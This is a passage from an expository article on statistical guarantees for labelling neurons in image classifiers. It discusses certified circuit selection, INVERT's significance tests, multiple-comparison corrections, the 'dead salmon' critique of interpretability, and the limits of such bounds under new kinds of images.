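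Yan and colleagues' guarantee for a set of frequent winners requires that the right label be on the list and that its true score exceed every other label's by a fixed amount. In the illustration with 10,000 images, a lead of 0.046 in accuracy would be enough for the right label to win a single run with 95% probability. The scores of near-synonyms such as "dog" and "hound" would rarely differ by that much. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same probe set, and an unrepresentative set would skew all their results.

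In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove a kind of stability that allows for new images. They study methods that take a set of example images, such as photographs of crocodiles, and select the neurons a network needs to recognise them. They run the selection on many random subsamples of the examples and keep only the neurons selected in nearly all of them.

Suppose each subsample leaves out each image with probability 0.9, and more than 95% of the subsamples select a certain neuron. If someone adds five images, about 59% (0.9⁵) of the subsamples will contain none of them. Even if the other 41% all selected a different neuron, at least 54% of all subsamples, a majority, would still select the original one. The guarantee therefore holds for any five added images, and it also covers removing or replacing images.

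In experiments on ImageNet and four collections of unusual images, the neurons that passed this test often recognised the category better than a larger set chosen in the ordinary way. The proof does not guarantee this improvement. It concerns which neurons the method selects, so a neuron can be a stable choice for "crocodile" without anyone knowing what it responds to.

### Testing a label against chance

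Network Dissection's IoU scores are low, so some of its matches may be coincidences. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVERT, a method that checks for this with a significance test. INVERT chooses the label with the highest AUC, computed on annotated photographs instead of the generated images that CoSy uses. If the concept and the activation are unrelated, the AUC is 0.5. The Mann–Whitney U test ranks all the images by activation and calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would put the images with the concept at least as far up or down the ranking as they are.

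For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, so chance could easily explain its score. INVERT's own labels for the neuron all had p-values below 0.005.

That comparison is less fair than it looks, because INVERT chose each label by searching for the best match among many candidates. Bykov and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet categories and 473 broader ones, and INVERT can also combine them. If a neuron's activations were unrelated to all 1,473 concepts, about seven of the concepts would still have p-values below 0.005 by chance, and the search would find them. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed risk by the number of labels, as Yan and colleagues' bound does. For a 5% risk, the chosen label would then need a p-value below about 0.00003.

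A tiny p-value doesn't mean that a label is good. If a label names a broad category that covers 5,000 of 50,000 images, an AUC of 0.52 would be more than four standard deviations from 0.5. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the label would hardly help anyone predict the neuron's activation.

Ruling out chance may also be too weak a test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, since several of its methods give plausible explanations for networks with random weights, and that researchers should test their findings against explicit alternatives. For instance, an untrained neuron might respond to bright images. Photographs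 of snow would then activate it more than most other images, and INVERT's test would correctly reject chance, even though the neuron had learned nothing about snow. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would show that such a label can arise without training.

INVERT does much better in practice than the bounds guarantee. It was tested on the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers, whose correct labels are known, and chose the right label out of 1,000 for 73% to 87% of them. It used 20,000 images, about 20 per category. For a sample of that size, Yan and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 0.5 for the AUC, so it could not have guaranteed any of these correct choices.

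### What the guarantees leave uncovered

A bound computed from a random sample applies only to images from the same source as the sample. Suppose a label's measured accuracy is 95%, with a margin of 2.3 percentage points, and 30% of the images the network processes in use are of a new kind. The label could be wrong on all of them, so the guaranteed accuracy falls from 92.7% to 0.7 × 92.7%, or about 65%. The bound doesn't measure how many images are of a new kind. A guarantee for every input in a stated range would avoid this problem, and Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, have begun to compute such guarantees for single layers of language models.

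The bounds also compare a label only with others on the list. INVERT labelled one neuron "African chameleon" when the list contained only the standard ImageNet concepts. Bykov and colleagues suspected that the network relied on watermarks, because some ImageNet categories contain many photographs with Chinese text printed over them. They added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, each group with its own label. The neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. A bound on the first label could still have been correct, because "African chameleon" may well have been the best label on the original list.

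None of these bounds on a label's score depends on how the neuron affects the network's decisions. If someone set all the weights leading out of a neuron to zero, its activations and every guarantee about its label would stay the same, but the neuron would no longer affect any decision. Hoeffding's inequality could also give a margin of error for the average loss of accuracy when researchers remove a neuron, because that loss is an average over images. Researchers would have to measure it on a random sample, and the result would again apply only to images from the same source.

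The proofs don't cover people's understanding of a label either. Yan and colleagues define a concept as a function that gives each image a probability of containing a particular thing. If SigLIP supplies the probabilities, a bound for "snowmobile" applies to how well the neuron matches SigLIP's scores for that word. If SigLIP also gives snowploughs high scores for "snowmobile", the bound can hold while a person who takes the word literally makes wrong predictions about the neuron.
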